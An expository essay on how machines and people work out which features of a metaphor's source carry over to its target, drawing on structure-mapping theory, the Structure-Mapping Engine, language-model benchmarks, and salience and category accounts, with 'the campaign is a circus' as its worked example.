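# Metaphor comprehension in machines and the problem of selecting what carries over

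## What a machine has to work out when a campaign is called a circus

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, usually of a quite different kind. "The campaign is a circus" has the same grammar as a literal statement such as "the campaign is a contest", but listeners don't conclude that the campaign takes place in a tent. Metaphors are common in ordinary speech. *The Career of Metaphor* (Bowdle and Gentner, 2005) cites a count of television programmes in which speakers used about one unique metaphor for every 25 words. A program that translates everyday text or answers questions about it will therefore encounter metaphors often, and each time it has to pick out the few facts about the borrowed concept that are part of the message.

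People know a good deal about circuses. The dictionary entry Merriam-Webster's *circus* mentions the tent, the feats of physical skill, the wild animal acts and the clowns, and most people could add the tickets and the excited children. Of eleven such facts, a typical listener applies three to the campaign, and part of a fourth:

| What people know about circuses | Does a listener apply it to the campaign? |
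|---|---|
| It takes place in a tent | No |
| It has elephants and other animals | No |
| It sells tickets | No |
| Children love it | No |
| It travels from town to town | No, although many campaigns do |
| Its performers have trained for years | No |
| Its crew keeps to a tight schedule | No |
| It has clowns | In part: some of the people involved look foolish |
| It puts on a spectacle | Yes |
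| Its performers compete for the crowd's attention | Yes |
| A great deal goes on at once, in apparent disorder | Yes |

Circuses travel, and so do most campaigns, but a speaker who calls a campaign a circus does not mean that it travels. A listener who applied a circus's training and tight scheduling to the campaign would turn an insult into praise.

Politicians and journalists use the word in much this way. In *How the 'circus' became the metaphor of choice in political rhetoric*, Lybeck (2023) collected cases from Britain and the United States. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, spoke in October 2022 of the governing party's "ridiculous, chaotic circus", and a few months later complained of a cycle of avoidable crises in which "the circus moves on". In January 2023, an opinion piece in the Washington Post used the word for Republicans' struggle to confirm a Speaker of the House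 of Representatives. Lybeck notes that circuses also have pleasant associations, such as daring, excitement and freedom, but thinks that political speakers use the image "without exception" to belittle an opponent. That is probably a little too strong, since the television network Showtime named a 2016 documentary series about American campaigning *The Circus*, with a subtitle that promised the greatest political show on earth, and used the word at least as much to advertise the spectacle as to deplore it. The writer Dea Birkett, a former circus performer, objected to the metaphor because it ignores the skill and composure of circus artists, so listeners don't carry over what she most admires about the circus.

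A speaker can also use a feature of the circus that listeners normally ignore. Merriam-Webster's *How to Use circus in a Sentence* quotes CNN's Nick Paton Walsh, who wrote in August 2025 that Ukraine's problem lay less in "the circus of diplomacy" than in "the horrors outside of the tent". Here the tent carries over as the boundary between the talks and the war. So a machine could not rely on any fixed list of transferable circus features.

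### The vocabulary of the field

A metaphor describes one concept, the *target*, by borrowing from another, the *source* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). The campaign is the target and the circus is the source. A *mapping* is a set of correspondences between elements of the two. For "love is a journey", the encyclopedia pairs the travellers with the lovers, obstacles on the road with problems in the relationship, and a dead end with a problem the couple cannot resolve.

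An *attribute* is a property of one thing, and a *relation* links two or more things. Gentner and Wolff (2000), in *Metaphor and Knowledge Change*, write the attribute of being red as Red(ball), with the thing it applies to in brackets. In the same notation, a relation has at least two entries in the brackets, as in SeeksAttentionOf(clown, crowd). Much of what a listener takes from the circus is relational. The listener drops the clown's red nose but carries over the clown's pursuit of the crowd's attention, which becomes the candidate's pursuit of the voters' attention. The candidate need not resemble a clown in any other way.

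*Salience* is how prominent a feature is in people's idea of a concept. Elephants are highly salient for circuses but don't carry over to the campaign, which suggests that salience alone is a poor guide to what does. In a clearer example from Bowdle and Gentner, everyone knows that computers become obsolete within a few years, but this has no bearing on "The mind is a computer". Features that are less salient can also carry over. Asked about televisions, people think of appliances that display pictures, but "Television is bubble gum for the mind", an example that Gentner and Wolff discuss, highlights mindless activity.

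*Aptness* is how well a metaphor's source captures important features of its target. In *Beyond Analogy*, Ichien and Holyoak (2026) take Aristotle's "Old age is the evening of life" as an apt metaphor and rearrange it into "Day is the life of evening". The analogy remains valid, because old age stands to life as evening stands to day whichever pair comes first, but the second sentence hardly illuminates anything.

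The last distinction is between *conventional* metaphors, which have an established meaning, and *novel* ones, whose meaning a listener must work out. Bowdle and Gentner class "A gene is a blueprint" as conventional because "blueprint" has long also meant anything that provides a plan. They class "Science is a glacier" as novel because "glacier" has no established figurative sense, so the listener has to infer that science progresses slowly but steadily. "Circus" is conventional, since Merriam-Webster gives it a separate sense for anything that suggests a circus by its frenzied activity, sensationalism or theatricality. A machine could therefore correctly interpret "the campaign is a circus" by looking up a stored meaning, without selecting which features of a circus apply. This makes success on conventional metaphors weaker evidence of understanding than success on novel ones.

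Even a good stock of meanings for the source would not settle how to read every metaphor. Bowdle and Gentner observe that "A child is a snowflake" implies that each child is unique, whereas "Youth is a snowflake" implies that youth soon passes. The source is the same in both sentences, so the difference must come from the target.

### Detecting, interpreting and drawing inferences

There are three separate things to do with the circus sentence, and a machine may be good at one and bad at another.

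Detection means noticing that "circus" is not literal here. Some early programs did this by checking whether a word appeared with kinds of words it doesn't normally go with. Human annotators follow a more careful procedure, which *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes for its own work on film reviews. The annotator reads the whole text, decides what a phrase means in context, and asks whether it has a more basic, more concrete meaning elsewhere. A phrase such as "a sunken ship of a movie" counts as a metaphor because it has such a meaning, and a comparison with that meaning makes sense of the contextual one.

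Fuoli and colleagues then had language models mark the metaphors in 94 reviews that people had already annotated. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of a model's marks that were correct with the share of the real metaphors it found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a median F1 of 0.79 after extra training on part of the annotated reviews. OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, reached 0.76 from a prompt containing worked examples. These are respectable scores on full texts, but the task doesn't test selection, because a model can mark "sunken ship" correctly without identifying what a film and a sunken ship have in common.

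Interpreting a metaphor means stating what it conveys, for example that the campaign is chaotic and showy. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) tested models on both detection and interpretation, using the same short noun metaphors. For detection, the model labelled a sentence as literal or metaphoric. For interpretation, it judged whether a paraphrase of a metaphor was apt. "The politician is transparent" is an apt paraphrase of "The politician is glass" but not of "The politician is a wall". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.905 on detection and 0.862 on interpretation, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.840 and 0.727. Seven of the eight models did better at detection. The exception, Mistral 7B, scored only 0.645 on detection and 0.765 on interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that detecting a metaphor is simply the easy first half of understanding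 it. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps between their scores on the two tasks are now more informative than the scores themselves.

Drawing further inferences means using the interpretation to work out what else is likely to be true. If the campaign is a circus, its policy proposals are probably getting little attention. In the usual test, a machine reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Meta4XNLI* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2024) contains such pairs in English and Spanish. For example, "You are very outgoing and open with the fans" implies that you have a good relationship with them and contradicts the claim that you ignore them. You might also meet them after each concert, but the sentence doesn't imply it. Researchers generally classify this as a test of interpretation, and often it measures only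 that. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri complain that many earlier collections created the sentence that follows by replacing the metaphor with its literal paraphrase, and the contradicting sentence by replacing it with an antonym. A machine can pass those tests by paraphrasing the metaphor, without drawing any further inferences.

### Carrying over too much, and too little

Interpretation and inference can each go wrong in two directions. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, illustrate the first with a teaching analogy that compares carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. In both, the level rises as long as more flows in than drains out. People also know that bubble bath makes for an enjoyable evening in the tub, but nobody infers that it should be added to the atmosphere. Gentner and Smith call a statement projected from source to target a *candidate inference*,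 which the reasoner still has to check. They report that people are highly selective about which candidate inferences they draw in the first place.

A program lacks this restraint unless somebody builds it in or the program learns it in training. ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, lists an elephant, a helium balloon, a wiener dog and a launching platform among the things found at a circus. A program that copied the whole list across would report that the campaign has a wiener dog. This error, called over-transfer, is easy to catch when the result is absurd. The balloon is harder to catch because many campaigns do have balloons, so the statement may be true even though it misreads the metaphor. A plausible error such as "the campaign's staff are highly trained" is the hardest to catch, because it reverses the speaker's point but nothing in the sentence obviously rules it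 out.

Under-transfer, or carrying over too little, is the opposite failure. "The campaign is an event" is a safe reading but nearly worthless. One way to detect the problem is to change the source. The same reading would fit if the speaker had called the campaign a funeral, so it includes nothing specific to circuses. Some tests accept such readings. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri quote an item from Fig-QA, a collection of creative metaphors with paired meanings, in which the accepted reading of "Money is a murderer" is "Money is bad", which would fit "Money is a disease" equally well. Li and colleagues built their noun metaphors from Fig-QA, and their interpretation scores may include some credit for similarly vague readings.

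A program can reduce over-transfer by keeping only the facts about circuses that it already has stored as true of the campaign, but this makes under-transfer worse. The filter excludes the elephants, but it also excludes anything the listener did not already know, and people often use metaphors to tell each other something new. Bowdle and Gentner point out that the computer metaphor changed psychology because it brought knowledge about computers into the study of the mind. The filter also keeps irrelevant facts that happen to be true of both things. They also note that dew and veils are both silent, though silence plays no part in "Dew is a veil".

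### Symbolic systems and language models

A *symbolic system* is a program that applies explicit rules to explicit, structured statements. ConceptNet holds statements of roughly this kind, such as "an elephant is located at a circus" and "a circus is a type of show". They came from volunteers and online dictionaries, and anyone can read them. Programs that interpret metaphor usually need more finely structured statements, similar to Gentner and Wolff's notation, and whoever writes them has to choose how to represent each fact. For example, the redness of a ball can be written as Red(ball), Color(ball, red) or Color(ball) = red. A person reads all three as the same fact, but a program that matches statements by their form treats the first as an attribute, the second as a relation and the third as a value on a dimension. Such a system also uses a rule to select what carries over, for instance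 "carry over a relation only if it connects to relations that already match". If the program concludes that the campaign has an elephant, a programmer can trace the statement and the rule responsible.

A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It breaks a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers, each of which recalculates them based on the surrounding text. From the final position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. Its knowledge of circuses is stored in the numerical weights that govern these calculations, which training adjusted over an enormous quantity of writing. It has no entry for "circus" that someone could consult or correct. A user can ask the model for an interpretation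 or, as Li and colleagues did in one test, give it a sentence followed by "The meaning of 'warm' is:" and let it continue. If the model selects features, it does so within its calculations. Li and colleagues found layers at which the vectors for metaphorical and literal sentences fall into separate groups, which is evidence that the model detects metaphor but doesn't show which features carried over.

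### Three points in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether shared structure is enough to determine what a metaphor means. According to structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, a listener matches the relations that source and target share, prefers those that form a connected system, and carries over whatever else in the source is connected to them. Ichien and Holyoak found that a valid analogy is necessary but not sufficient for people to accept a metaphor as good. Researchers have not settled what else is needed or whether a program could compute it.

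The next dispute is about who supplies the representation, the form in which a system holds what it knows. If a programmer describes the circus and the campaign in statements that correspond, the programmer has done much of the selecting before the program starts.

That objection doesn't apply to language models, since nobody writes their knowledge down for them, but another does. Sanchez-Bayona (2025) found in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* that the models' results depended more on features like sentence length and shared wording than on whether the text contained a metaphor. A model that answers "chaotic" when asked about the campaign may have mapped one domain onto the other, or it may have learned from newspapers that "political circus" and "chaos" often appear together.

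## Structure mapping as an account of what carries over

Structure-mapping theory is a set of rules for choosing which facts about a source carry over, and the rules don't depend on the subject matter. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed it in place of a simpler idea, that a comparison improves with the number of features its two sides share. Counting shared features works reasonably well for literal comparisons but not for analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and it makes no difference to the analogy whether both are cylindrical. Gentner also points out that "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. All that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

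Gentner sorted knowledge by its form, separating attributes such as Yellow(sun) from relations such as Attracts(sun, planet). The entries in brackets are called arguments, and a higher-order relation has whole statements among its arguments. For example, Causes[Attracts(sun, planet), RevolvesAround(planet, sun)] means that the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it. A logician could always rewrite a relation as an attribute, so the formulas are meant to reflect how a person thinks about the situation. Large(sun) counts as an attribute, even though it implicitly compares the sun with other stars, because those stars are not part of the situation under discussion.

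A listener who hears that the atom is like the solar system pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. Under Gentner's rules, the listener then drops attributes, such as the sun's yellow colour, and tries to keep relations, preferring those that belong to a connected system. This preference, which Gentner named the systematicity principle, addresses the harder problem of choosing which relations to keep.

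The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. The difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron, and the difference in temperature does not, although MoreMassiveThan(sun, planet) and HotterThan(sun, planet) have the same form. Mass belongs to a system in which each relation constrains the others. The gravitational force between two bodies is F = G·m₁·m₂ / R², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body moves more. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. In the atom an electrical force replaces gravity, but mass, distance, attraction and revolution depend on one another in the same way. Neither system involves temperature. Gentner didn't assume that listeners know the equations, only that they have some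 sense of how force, mass and motion are related.

One of Gentner's examples compares heat escaping from a house to water in a vessel. A listener may know that the vessel has a lid and that puncturing it makes the water flow out. The puncture is the more useful fact to carry over, and its formula is more deeply nested. Causes{And[Puncture(vessel), Contain(vessel, water)], FlowFrom(water, vessel)} has one more level than And[Contain(vessel, water), OnTopOf(lid, vessel)]. A program can count these levels without knowing what the words mean. A rule that simply favoured causes would also select the puncture, but Gentner rejected that rule as too narrow.

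### How the two sides line up

Two more constraints determine which elements may correspond. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate them with a short analogy: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." *Parallel connectivity* means that if two statements correspond, the arguments in matching roles must correspond too. The two chasers, Fido and Fluffy, are therefore paired, as are the two animals being chased, Fluffy and Squeaky. *One-to-one correspondence* means that each element has at most one counterpart, so Fluffy in the first sentence cannot also be paired with Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal.

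These constraints help explain why relations tend to carry over more often than attributes. Suppose the circus tent and a candidate's tie are both striped. That match pairs the tent with the tie, and nothing else follows from it. A matching relation pairs at least two things, and those pairings limit what every other statement about the same things can match. Higher-order relations connect these statements to one another. A large set of consistent matches is therefore much less likely to arise by accident than a shared attribute such as stripes.

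In practice, the bar on attributes is not absolute. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) explain that attributes take part in SME's matching, but relational systems usually prevail because of the preference for systematicity. When the relational structure is shallow, a rich match between objects can prevail instead, as in "The road is a silvery ribbon".

Relations have to match as well. In the 1983 version of the theory, two statements could correspond only if they had the same predicate. Gentner thought that allowing merely similar predicates would lead to a regress, because one would have to explain their similarity by the similarity of their parts, and so on. Gentner and Forbus allow some redescription. Given "Fido raced around after Fluffy. Likewise, Mary repeatedly texted Fred", people may redescribe both events as pursuit, which makes the statements match. The circus metaphor also needs redescription,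 because a trapeze artist and a candidate at a rally are doing different things, and their actions match only under some common description, such as seeking attention.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine

SME, the program that implements these rules, dates from 1986. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner described it in full in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (1989). The program takes two structured descriptions and returns a mapping between them. At first, researchers wrote most of these descriptions by hand.

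Gentner and Forbus show how structure mapping works with an analogy between water and heat. In the source, water flows through a pipe from a large beaker to a small vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. The beaker is also wider than the vial. In the target, heat flows along a metal bar from warm coffee to an ice cube, and the coffee has the higher temperature. The description of the target does not include the cause of this flow.

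1. **Local matches.** SME pairs statements that have the same predicate, and also pairs their arguments, without checking whether the results are compatible. The difference in pressure matches the difference in temperature, but so does the difference in width. Water matches coffee because both are liquids, and it also matches heat because both flow.
2. **Kernels.** SME groups the local matches into clusters, called kernels, that respect one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity. It scores each kernel by the number of predicates in it and the depth of their structure, so that a deep kernel beats a shallow one with the same number of statements. The winning kernel pairs pressure with temperature and the flow of water with the flow of heat.
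3. **Merged mappings.** SME starts from the best kernel and adds any others that are compatible with it. Here none are. Water already corresponds to heat, so it cannot also correspond to coffee, and the difference in temperature already has the difference in pressure as its counterpart. SME then looks in the source for statements that belong to the matched system but have no counterpart in the target. It finds that the difference in pressure causes the flow, and it projects the candidate inference that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

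The restriction to statements within the matched system is essential, because without it the mapping could produce the false inference that the campaign has an elephant. *Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997) describes copying from source to target without such a limit as "too profligate to be useful".

### The circus sentence, worked by hand

The same steps apply to "The campaign is a circus". What follows is an illustration and not output from SME, and its scoring rule is much simpler than the program's. Suppose that a listener's knowledge consists of these statements:

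| Source: the circus | Target: the campaign |
|---|---|
| SeeksAttentionOf(performers, crowd) | SeeksAttentionOf(candidates, voters) |
| Stages(performers, circus stunts) | Stages(candidates, campaign stunts) |
| Causes[SeeksAttentionOf(performers, crowd), Stages(performers, circus stunts)] | Causes[SeeksAttentionOf(candidates, voters), Stages(candidates, campaign stunts)] |
| Distracts(circus stunts, crowd) | |
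| Causes[Stages(performers, circus stunts), Distracts(circus stunts, crowd)] | |
| Striped(tent) | |

Local matching produces four pairs of statements. The two statements about seeking attention match, which pairs performers with candidates and the crowd with voters. The two statements about staging also match, which again pairs performers with candidates and pairs circus stunts with campaign stunts. The campaign's only Causes statement matches both of the circus's Causes statements, because this step compares only predicates. Striped(tent) has no match in the campaign.

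One of the two Causes matches now fails. If "staging causes distraction" corresponded to "seeking attention causes staging", parallel connectivity would require staging to correspond to seeking attention and distracting to correspond to staging, but the relations in each pair differ. The other Causes match pairs seeking with seeking and staging with staging, so it forms a kernel with the two simpler matches.

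The kernel's score is one point for each matching pair of statements, plus one point for each pair that sits inside a matching higher-order statement. The Causes pair gets 1 point, the seeking pair 2 and the staging pair 2, for a total of 5. Three unconnected matches would score only 3. This illustrates systematicity, since the number of matches is the same and only the connection between them raises the score.

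There is only one kernel, so nothing remains to merge. The circus description still has a statement with no counterpart, that staging the stunts causes them to distract the crowd. Part of it, Stages(performers, circus stunts), is already in the mapping, so the whole statement belongs to the matched system. Replacing each circus element with its counterpart gives:

Causes[Stages(candidates, campaign stunts), Distracts(campaign stunts, voters)]

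In words, the candidates' stunts distract the voters. This candidate inference was not in the description of the campaign, and it is close to what people usually mean when they call a campaign a circus.

The striped tent is not carried over because no statement links its stripes to attention, stunts or distraction. Projecting it would also require inventing something in the campaign to correspond to the tent. If the campaign's description did include Striped(tie), the stripes would match and earn one point. The match would join the final mapping, since neither the tent nor the tie has another counterpart. Gentner and Kurtz confirm that SME keeps object matches that are compatible with the best relational match. But the match would produce no inference, so the listener would learn nothing new about the campaign.

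The result depends on how the circus is described. With Delights(circus stunts, crowd) in place of Distracts, the same procedure would conclude that campaign stunts delight the voters. If the description also said that years of training enable the performers to stage their stunts, that fact would connect to the matched system too, and the procedure would infer that the candidates are highly trained. Gentner and Forbus leave it to a later step, outside SME, to check whether an inference holds in the target and whether it matters to the reasoner's goal. Gentner's 1983 paper defends this separation by arguing that an analogy could not convey anything new if the rules for interpreting it accepted only what was already plausible. Readers can likewise work out what "Man bites dog" means before they decide whether to believe it.

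### Do people select this way?

People often learn the analogy between the solar system and the atom at school, so a good fit there could just reflect what they were taught. Clement and Gentner (1991), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, avoided this problem by inventing analogies about imaginary planets. Their 1989 technical report on the same three experiments gives the materials and results in detail.

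One source passage described the Tams, creatures that grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies. It contained two key facts, each with its own cause. A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly because it has exhausted the minerals in one spot and must move, and a grown Tam cannot live on a new rock because its underbelly has adapted to the old one. The target passage described robots that gather data with probes. The robots also sometimes shut down their probes and cannot gather data on a new planet, but only one of these facts had the same cause as in the source. In one version, the robots shut down their probes because they have exhausted the data in one place, and they cannot change planets because the probes are too delicate to survive the flight. In the other, they shut down their probes because their computers overheat, and they cannot change planets because the probes have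 adapted to one planet. Each fact therefore had the same cause as in the source for some students and a different cause for others, so a general preference for one fact could not explain the result.

In the first experiment, students rated how well each fact supported the analogy. In the other two, Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the target passage and asked students to predict something new about the robots from the analogy with the Tams. In each experiment, half the students were a control group who read only the target passages.

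| Task | Students | Fact with a shared cause | Fact with a different cause | Control group, same two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each fact from 1 to 7 | 48 | 6.28 | 4.89 | 5.22 and 5.31 |
| Predict a new fact | 32 | 53% | 12% | 12% and 12% |
| Predict a new fact, with the source memorised | 48 | 53% | 22% | 11% and 7% |

Most of the remaining predictions concerned other facts. The control group's figures rule out the simplest rival explanation, that the facts with shared causes were just more important or more obvious in the target passage. When students in the first experiment had to choose one of the two facts, they picked the one with the shared cause 76 times out of 96. In 56 of those 76 cases, they cited the similar cause as their reason. Some students who picked the other fact also cited a shared cause, but they had read it into the passage.

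The results were less clear when students had to memorise the source. For one of the three passages, they predicted the two facts equally often. Clement and Gentner attributed this to poor learning, since 42% of the students had made a mistake on a test of that source passage. Among the 14 who made no mistakes, half predicted the fact with the shared cause and 28% predicted the other. The explanation is plausible, but 14 people is a small sample.

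Clement and Gentner describe systematicity as a filter, but the ratings look more like a preference, since students gave the fact with the different cause 4.89 out of 7, which is above the midpoint of the scale. Because the connections in the passages were all causal, the experiments support a preference for facts with matching causes but cannot show that other higher-order relations would work equally well, as Gentner's purely formal principle implies. Clement and Gentner ask whether a weaker link, such as two facts regularly occurring together, would have the same effect. Students in the first experiment also had much more time than a listener in ordinary conversation, who has a second or two for the circus sentence. They took about two hours over four analogies and had to write down which objects corresponded before they rated anything.

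### From analogy to metaphor

Gentner's theory was about analogy, but she already suggested in the 1983 paper that many metaphors, perhaps most, are analogies. When A. E. Housman wrote that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat, he was comparing the poet's relation to poetry with the terrier's relation to the rat, regardless of how poet or terrier looks. Other metaphors depend on an attribute, as when "She's a giraffe" means she is tall.

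Gentner and Clement (1988), in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, classified metaphors by whether the things compared share relations, attributes or both. "A tire is like a shoe" is relational, since a moving body uses either one to make contact with the ground. "Pancakes are like nickels" is attributional, since both are round. "Plant stems are like drinking straws" is a double metaphor, since both are long and thin and both carry liquid upwards to nourish a living thing. Gentner and Clement included similes because they thought people interpret them in much the same way as metaphors. They predicted that people would look for relational interpretations, and would find a metaphor more apt the more relational their interpretation of it was.

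In Gentner and Clement's first experiment, 20 students described individual things, including cigarettes and time bombs, without knowing that metaphors would follow. They then interpreted comparisons such as "Cigarettes are like time bombs" and rated how apt they were. One student described a time bomb as a device with a detonator and a timer, and a cigarette as chopped tobacco in a paper roll. None of these details appeared in the student's interpretation, which was that both do their damage after a period in which no damage may be evident. Trained judges rated how much each interpretation drew on relations and how much on attributes. There were eight comparisons, each shown in its normal order to half the students and reversed to the other half, and relations scored higher than attributes in all 16 versions. Students found comparisons more apt when the interpretations were more relational,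 with a correlation of 0.65.

The second experiment used 10 students and 24 new comparisons, eight from each category. Aptness again rose with relational content (correlation 0.55) and fell with attributional content (correlation −0.42). The double metaphors provide the best test because they let students choose between relations and attributes. Students' interpretations of these metaphors averaged 3.9 out of 5 for relational content and about 3 for attributional content, so they favored relations but did not discard attributes.

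The size of the advantage depends on the measure. Gentner and Clement also had raters sort the words of the first experiment's responses by grammatical type, counting, for instance, transitive verbs and prepositions as relational and ordinary nouns and adjectives as attributional. By this cruder measure, 37% of the words in the interpretations were relational and 31% attributional, against 39% and 38% in the descriptions of the separate things. The difference is in the direction that structure mapping predicts, but it is small. The correlations with aptness also need some care, because students rated how clever, interesting and worthwhile a comparison was, which is looser than aptness in the usual sense. "Pancakes are like nickels" may have scored badly because it is dull, whatever kind of predicate it uses.

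The judges had trouble with words that look like attributes but have relational meanings. "X is soporific" has one argument, but it means that X puts people to sleep. Gentner and Clement gave such words moderate credit on both scales. "Chaotic", probably the most likely one-word reading of the circus sentence, is similar. Chaotic(campaign) has the form of an attribute, but a campaign is chaotic because its events interrupt and compete with one another. Structure mapping can therefore accommodate the word if someone first spells out those relations. The line between attributes and relations then depends partly on how much a person spells out.

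These experiments test the preference for relations over attributes, but not whether people prefer connected relations when they interpret a metaphor. To support that second preference, Gentner and Clement relied on the work with the Tams and the robots, and on the assumption that people treat relational metaphors as they treat analogies. They also set aside metaphors like Dylan Thomas's "a star of faith pure as the drifting bread", which can't be analysed as a one-to-one correspondence because it suggests many criss-crossing connections and no single best mapping.

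### What Gentner and Forbus claim for SME

Researchers on analogy now accept much of the theory. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports general agreement that people align matching relations and pair objects by their roles in those relations. Gentner and Forbus's article, published in December 2025, makes larger claims for the program.

Gentner and Forbus argue that SME is a good model of human thinking partly because it compares the two sides before it projects anything. Some rival programs first pick out a structure in the source and then impose it on the target, so they have to decide in advance what matters. In SME, the relevant structure emerges from the comparison. Gentner and Forbus think this explains how a child who compares two things can notice a pattern they had not seen in either one alone. They also cite an experiment that timed people's responses to reversed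 metaphors as evidence that people compare before they project.

Gentner and Forbus also argue that SME should be able to model many different tasks, because structure-mapping theory holds that the same process operates throughout human thought. CogSketch, a system that turns drawings into structured descriptions and uses SME to compare them, scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Gentner and Forbus add that SME could not have picked up the answers from the web, because it was not trained on web data. SME is also used in worksheets for geoscience classes, where it compares a student's sketch with the instructor's and uses the differences to select advice that the instructor has written. More than 30 of these worksheets are available online. These applications are good evidence that the matching procedure is not specific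 to one kind of material, but they are less direct evidence about metaphor, since neither a pattern test nor a geology sketch requires anyone to work out what a speaker meant.

Gentner and Forbus also recommend analogical learning to AI researchers more generally. They say it needs less data than deep learning, can take in examples one at a time, and produces models that people can inspect. They think it is an open question whether generative AI can do analogical processing without a symbolic system. Their group has combined the two approaches, using deep learning to help produce CogSketch's inputs. It has also paired language models with a symbolic language system to improve how a program learns by reading.

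## Accounts based on salience, categories and the speaker's purpose

SME can interpret the circus sentence without information about which facts about circuses come to mind most easily or why the speaker mentioned circuses. Other researchers think that listeners rely on this kind of information. Some argue that whether a feature carries over depends on how prominent it is, and others that it depends on the speaker's purpose. In two other accounts, the selection happens earlier, in the meaning of the word "circus" or in a set of mappings that speakers of a language already share.

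### Salience imbalance

In 1979 the psychologist Andrew Ortony tried to explain why reversing a metaphor changes its meaning. Gentner and Clement discuss the example "Billboards are like warts", which means that billboards are ugly bumps on the landscape. "Warts are like billboards" means something else, perhaps that warts are a prominent form of advertising. A literal comparison such as "Billboards are like placards" means much the same in either order.

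Ortony's explanation was that ugliness is highly salient in people's idea of warts but not in their idea of billboards. What billboards share with placards is salient in both. He expressed this by changing a formula that Amos Tversky had published two years earlier. In Tversky's contrast model, the similarity of a target a to a source b is

s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of the target and the source. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only the target has, and B − A those that only the source has. The function f measures the combined salience of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky gave the target's unshared features more weight than the source's, so the score can change when the two sides swap places. The shared features, however, contribute the same amount in either order. Ortony let the salience of a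 feature depend on which thing it belongs to:

s(a, b) = θ·f_B(A ∩ B) − α·f_A(A − B) − β·f_B(B − A)

Each shared feature now counts in proportion to its salience in the source. Suppose ugliness has a salience of 0.9 in warts and 0.2 in billboards. It then adds 0.9θ to the score for "Billboards are like warts" but only 0.2θ to the score for "Warts are like billboards".

This suggests carrying over the features that the two sides share and that are prominent in the source but not in the target. Circuses and most campaigns involve travel, but it isn't part of the message. The rule correctly excludes travel if it is about equally prominent in people's ideas of both. Disorder is more prominent in circuses, so the rule selects it. The rule excludes elephants because campaigns don't have them. It can also select relations, such as seeking a crowd's attention, because Ortony's features include them.

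Like any rule that keeps only shared features, the salience account has trouble when a metaphor tells the listener something new. Ortony suggested that a metaphor can promote a feature, making it more salient in the target. But that helps only if the listener already has some idea that the target has the feature, for example that campaigns tend to be disorderly.

Ortony and three colleagues tested the theory in *Salience, Similes, and the Asymmetry of Similarity* (1985). People had stronger preferences about the order of the terms in similes than in literal comparisons. In both, the shared features were more salient in the source than in the target, and the gap seemed larger for similes. Gentner and Clement accept this as evidence that metaphors involve more salience imbalance, but not that the imbalance determines how people interpret them. In one of the studies, the researchers wrote the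 interpretations themselves. In another, people rated salience only after reading the comparison, which could have changed how prominent the features seemed. To show that salience selects features, a researcher would have to measure it before people read the comparison.

Imbalance also seems to be a poor guide to which metaphors are good. *An Investigation of the Similarity and Contrast Models of Metaphorical and Categorical Semantic Processing* reports experiments in which people found comparisons with greater imbalance more metaphorical, as Ortony predicted, but rated them as worse metaphors.

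### The source as the name of a category

The psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar argued in 1990 that "The campaign is a circus" puts the campaign in a category called "circus", as its grammar suggests, rather than making a disguised comparison. The category is ad hoc, which means that people put it together for the occasion and it has no established name.

The theory requires words to be able to refer at two levels, which Glucksberg calls dual reference in *The psycholinguistics of metaphor*. His example is "shark", which can refer to the fish or to predatory creatures in general, of which the fish is an outstanding example. People use brand names the same way when they call any paper tissue a Kleenex. In "Cambodia was Vietnam's Vietnam", the first "Vietnam" refers to the country and the second to the category of disastrous military interventions. In the circus sentence, the lower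 level would be the troupe with its tent and acrobats, and the upper level might be showy, disorderly events of any kind.

The category determines which properties carry over. Glucksberg's description of the literal shark includes being vicious, aggressive and tenacious, as well as swimming and having fins and leathery skin. His description of the metaphorical shark keeps the first three properties but omits the fins, because a creature can be predatory without them. In Glucksberg and Haught's (2006) terms, a lawyer placed in this category inherits its properties. Likewise, the campaign can belong to the category of showy, disorderly events, which need not involve elephants.

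Dual reference explains why reversing a metaphor can change its meaning. "My surgeon was a butcher" is an insult, but "My butcher is a surgeon" is a compliment, because the reversed sentence puts someone in a different category. Dual reference also explains why a speaker can turn "My lawyer is a shark" into "My lawyer is like a shark" and still make sense, since "shark" can name the category or the fish. Literal statements are harder to convert between these forms. "Coffee is like tea" is true but "Coffee is tea" is false, and "Robins are birds" becomes odd with "like" added.

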